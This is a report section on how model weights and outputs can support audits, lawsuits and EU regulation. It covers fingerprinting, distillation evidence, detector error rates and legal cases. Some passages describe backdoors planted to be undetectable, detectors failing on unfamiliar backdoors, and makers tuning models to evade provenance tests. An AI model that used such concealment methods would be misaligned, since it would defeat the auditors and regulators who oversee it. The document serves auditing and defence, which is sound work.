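Many student models, which are trained on another model's outputs, don't start from random weights, and this can cause confusion about which model they were built from. For example, DeepSeek made several small reasoning models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. A weight fingerprint would correctly link these students to Qwen or Llama, but not to R1, even though they learned to reason from its answers.

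Evidence of distillation has to come mainly from the student's output. In tests by Yin, Morris and colleagues, further training helped show whether a student had learned from DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini. Those tests had only two known candidate teachers, but an investigator may not have a complete list. General similarity is weak evidence because models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions, according to research cited by Zhang and Goldstein. A student may also have picked up a teacher's phrases from web pages that quote the teacher.

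Rare knowledge is more convincing evidence. Zhang and Goldstein describe a dispute over whether Llama3-V was a copy of MiniCPM. The accusers asked Llama3-V to read ancient Chinese oracle bone inscriptions, which few models could do. Success on such a test suggests a connection, but it could result from copied weights, training on the other model's answers, or training on the same unusual data. If both models' weights are available, comparing them can at least show whether they were copied. A model's owner can also watermark its outputs so that distillation can be detected later, as authors can watermark their texts.

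## How far weight evidence can support audits, lawsuits and regulation

A site that hosts LoRA adapters might scan every upload for backdoors. Suppose its detector catches 99% of bad adapters and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and 10 of the site's 10,000 adapters are bad. The detector will flag about 10 bad adapters and about 100 good ones, so a flagged adapter has only a 9% chance of being bad:

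$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 9{,}990} \approx 0.09$$

The scan is still useful because it leaves the site's staff about 110 adapters to examine instead of 10,000. Running a second detector with the same error rates on those 110 would leave about 10 bad adapters and one harmless one, but only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Detectors that both rely on singular values will probably flag many of the same unusual but harmless adapters.

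A lawsuit usually concerns one model that someone already has reason to suspect. If the other evidence makes guilt and innocence equally likely, a flag from the same detector raises the probability of guilt to 99%. That calculation doesn't apply if the accuser found the model by testing many models. Testing 100 innocent models at a false-positive rate of 1% gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

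All of this assumes that the error rates are known, but researchers often estimate them from very few models. If a detector's true false-positive rate is $p$, its chance of wrongly flagging none of $n$ good adapters is $(1-p)^n$. For 10 adapters, this chance falls to 5% only when $p$ reaches about 26%. Ten correct results therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a false-positive rate of up to about 26%, which would mean about 2,600 false alarms on the hosting site.

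| Tests without an error | Highest error rate still compatible with the result |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The tests also have to be independent and similar to the cases the detector will be used on. Ten adapters trained from one seed on the same examples are closer to one independent test than to ten. Zhu and colleagues' exact test, which shuffles a model's units, avoids this problem because its false-positive rate is derived mathematically rather than estimated from a sample of models.

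### When the maker has something to hide

Published error rates for tests of a model's origin or training come mostly from models whose makers weren't trying to hide either. A maker who is trying to hide them can run the known tests before release and keep changing the model until it passes. The published rates are therefore a poor guide to how often the tests will catch deliberate concealment.

Disguising a copied model weakens a negative fingerprint result much more than a positive one. Suppose half of all suspected models are copies, and a fingerprint test detects 99% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of other models. A model that doesn't match has a 1% chance of being a copy. If disguise cuts the detection rate to 50%, that chance rises to 34%, while a model that matches still has a 98% chance of being a copy. An auditor can therefore rely on a match, but should be much more reluctant to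 clear a model that doesn't match.

Comparisons of weights have done best in robustness tests, where researchers deliberately modify models and check whether a method still works. Many comparisons still identify a model's parent after fine-tuning or after the weights are rearranged, though heavy pruning and very long further training weaken them. Watermarks are less durable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which common changes such as fine-tuning, merging and quantisation made watermarks undetectable. It also lists deliberate concealment, merged models and distillation as unsolved problems for tracing a model's ancestry.

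Methods for detecting bad behaviour have a worse record. Several did no better than guessing on unfamiliar backdoors, even though nobody had designed those backdoors to evade them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also prove that, for certain kinds of network, a developer can plant a backdoor that nobody can find efficiently, even with full access to the weights.

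A maker can also plant false clues. Array names and configuration files are easy to fake, but to make a model share billions of weight values with another, the maker would have to give up training it independently.

### Regulation in the EU

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

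The Commission's AI Office normally starts by requesting information. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may evaluate a model to check compliance if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

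If the Commission does evaluate a model, it can get far more access than most researchers have. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer's employees have. Evaluators may also inspect and modify the system's state as they interact with the model, which would help with methods based on activations. The regulation's list of examples doesn't include training data or earlier checkpoints, although employee-level access might cover both. An evaluator who wants to study a weight change should explicitly request the earlier checkpoint.

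Any result would then have to withstand criticism from the developer's experts. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings, and outside technical experts hired by the developer can see the file. An urgent order to keep a model off the market needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. A statistical result from the weights might justify an urgent order even if it wouldn't justify a fine.

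Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used at every stage of training. The table compares some requirements in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) with what an investigator could check without the developer's records.

| The summary must give | What an investigator could check |
| --- | --- |
| The existing model that the developer modified, if any | Shared weights are strong evidence, if the existing model's weights are available |
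| Models used for distillation | The weights reveal little; similar outputs may provide a lead |
| Large public datasets | Tests on a whole collection may work, given a fair comparison set |
| The top 10% of scraped web domains, by amount of content | Some sites leave distinctive tokens in the tokenizer |
| The amount of each type of data, in three broad ranges | No method has worked at frontier scale |

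So among the disclosure requirements, weights are best suited to checking the name of the existing model. Estimates of the data mixture would be less useful, even if accurate, because the Commission doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mixture. The notice also rules out work-by-work checks by the AI Office, which leaves membership inference to rightsholders and their lawyers.

In early 2026, the more basic problem was that few summaries existed, which can be established without analysing weights. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found five by 12 January, none of them from a major developer. The AI Office couldn't penalise anyone until August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

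### Copyright cases

A plaintiff who sues over training has to show that the developer copied a particular work. A model's general subject matter, or the share of books in its training data, can't prove that. In three prominent rulings from 2025, the evidence came from the companies' conduct and records or from their models' output.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal judge based his ruling on which books Anthropic had downloaded or bought and scanned, and on how it had stored and used the copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, both sides accepted that Meta had trained its Llama models on the authors' books, but even prompts designed to extract the books produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. An investigator who had relied on extraction might have wrongly concluded that Meta hadn't trained on the books.

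The Munich Regional Court relied on model output in a case that GEMA, a German music-rights society, brought against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court compared these answers with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were so long and complex. It concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that memorising them was itself a form of copying.

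Extracting a long, unpredictable passage from a model is the method in this report most likely to persuade a court. A membership score is weaker evidence because researchers dispute whether anyone can establish its false-positive rate for a large model with secret training data. The score might still help a claimant decide which company to sue or which records to request.

In Europe, the training summaries could serve the same purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, rightsholders will learn the names of a developer's web crawlers and when they collected data. If a site isn't among the top domains, the Commission recommends that developers tell its rightsholders on request whether they scraped it, but answering is voluntary. Rightsholders can also go to court and seek remedies under EU law on enforcing intellectual property.

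### Security review of open models

Companies that build on open models don't always know, or tell their customers, where the models came from. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In the report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists the models' origin, data, training and possible distillation among the investigation's subjects.

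*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. They include a sourcing standard for models, an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the AI components in a product) and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

The committees learned which models companies were using mainly by asking the companies for documents and briefings. Airbnb said it ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and DoorDash said it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither had paid the Chinese developers, so spending records would have shown little of this use.

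An agency could use weight fingerprints to check a supplier's answers. It could require the weights of a model that a contractor wants to use and compare them with, say, 200 public base models. With a p-value threshold of 0.01, an unrelated model would produce two false matches on average. A threshold of 0.00005 would keep the chance of any false match to about 1%. The best tests can still detect related models at that threshold, because their p-values for such models can be far smaller. A weak similarity score is much less useful. The score behind the accusation that Huawei copied Qwen, for example, did not settle the dispute.

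Checking one product against a fixed list of candidate models is feasible because the candidates' weights are public. Casper and colleagues point out that tracing every model on a site such as Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current methods. Ordinary customers of Airbnb or DoorDash couldn't run the test because they never receive the weights of those companies' models.

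A match also can't show whether a model is safe. The House report found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Weight-based detectors might help, but they need reference models from the same base model, which take time to make. In June 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed that the US Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. That is long enough to compare weights and examine the tokenizer, but probably too short to train and validate reference models for a large new system.

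A distilled model does not inherit the original model's weights, so accusations of distillation need other evidence. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious account activity, such as new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage.

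Such evidence also needs checking. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025. The date or the model name must be wrong. The error doesn't disprove the wider accusation, but a defence lawyer could easily use it to challenge the advisory's reliability.

### A leaked frontier model with no known base model

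Miqu-1-70b was a comparatively easy case because Mistral had built it from a public model. A frontier developer is more likely to train its own base model and keep it secret. Suppose the finished model leaks, with no account of where it came from.

An investigator could start by comparing the leaked file with every public model of a similar shape. A match would be very informative, but the likely result is no match, which would fit any company that trains from scratch. A developer that suspected the file was its own could learn much more by comparing it with internal checkpoints. If the file were an ordinary copy, this would settle ownership without having to trust the leaker.

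The embeddings, and the tokenizer if it leaked too, could give clues about the pretraining text. With working code, the investigator could also try to extract books and estimate the pretraining mixture from generated text.

Without the base model, there is no weight change to analyse, so most of the methods for studying fine-tuning would be unavailable. The investigator couldn't calculate TRACE scores or an implicit reward, or train an introspection adapter. Using reference models instead would be unrealistically expensive, because a membership test with 128 of them, the number Hayes and colleagues used, would mean training a frontier model 128 times.

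A regulator or court that can reach the model's maker could answer most of the open questions from the maker's records. This is a far better way to learn what the reward was or whether a dataset was included than analyzing the weights. A court can order a company to hand over its dataset lists, training code and reward definitions, and lawyers can question its staff under oath. In the EU, developers face fines if they don't answer an information request or if they give incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

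Records can still be false, incomplete or hard to use. After OpenAI let news publishers search its training data in 2024, the publishers' lawyers said that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching it in under three weeks. The model's maker may also be unknown or outside the court's reach, and then the weights may be the only evidence.

An auditor who has both the weights and the developer's training records can use the weights to help test the records. If the developer supplies the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, the auditor can rerun a few stretches of training and see whether the results match the checkpoints, allowing for the small numerical differences that normally occur between runs.

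Some researchers want developers to produce stronger records during training. Casper and colleagues describe proof of training, in which a developer creates cryptographic evidence that lets others verify facts about a training run without seeing the private data. They consider it too expensive at present for models with billions of weights and trillions of training examples. Current versions mostly verify simple facts, such as whether the data included a particular item, and can't yet cover more complicated safety training.
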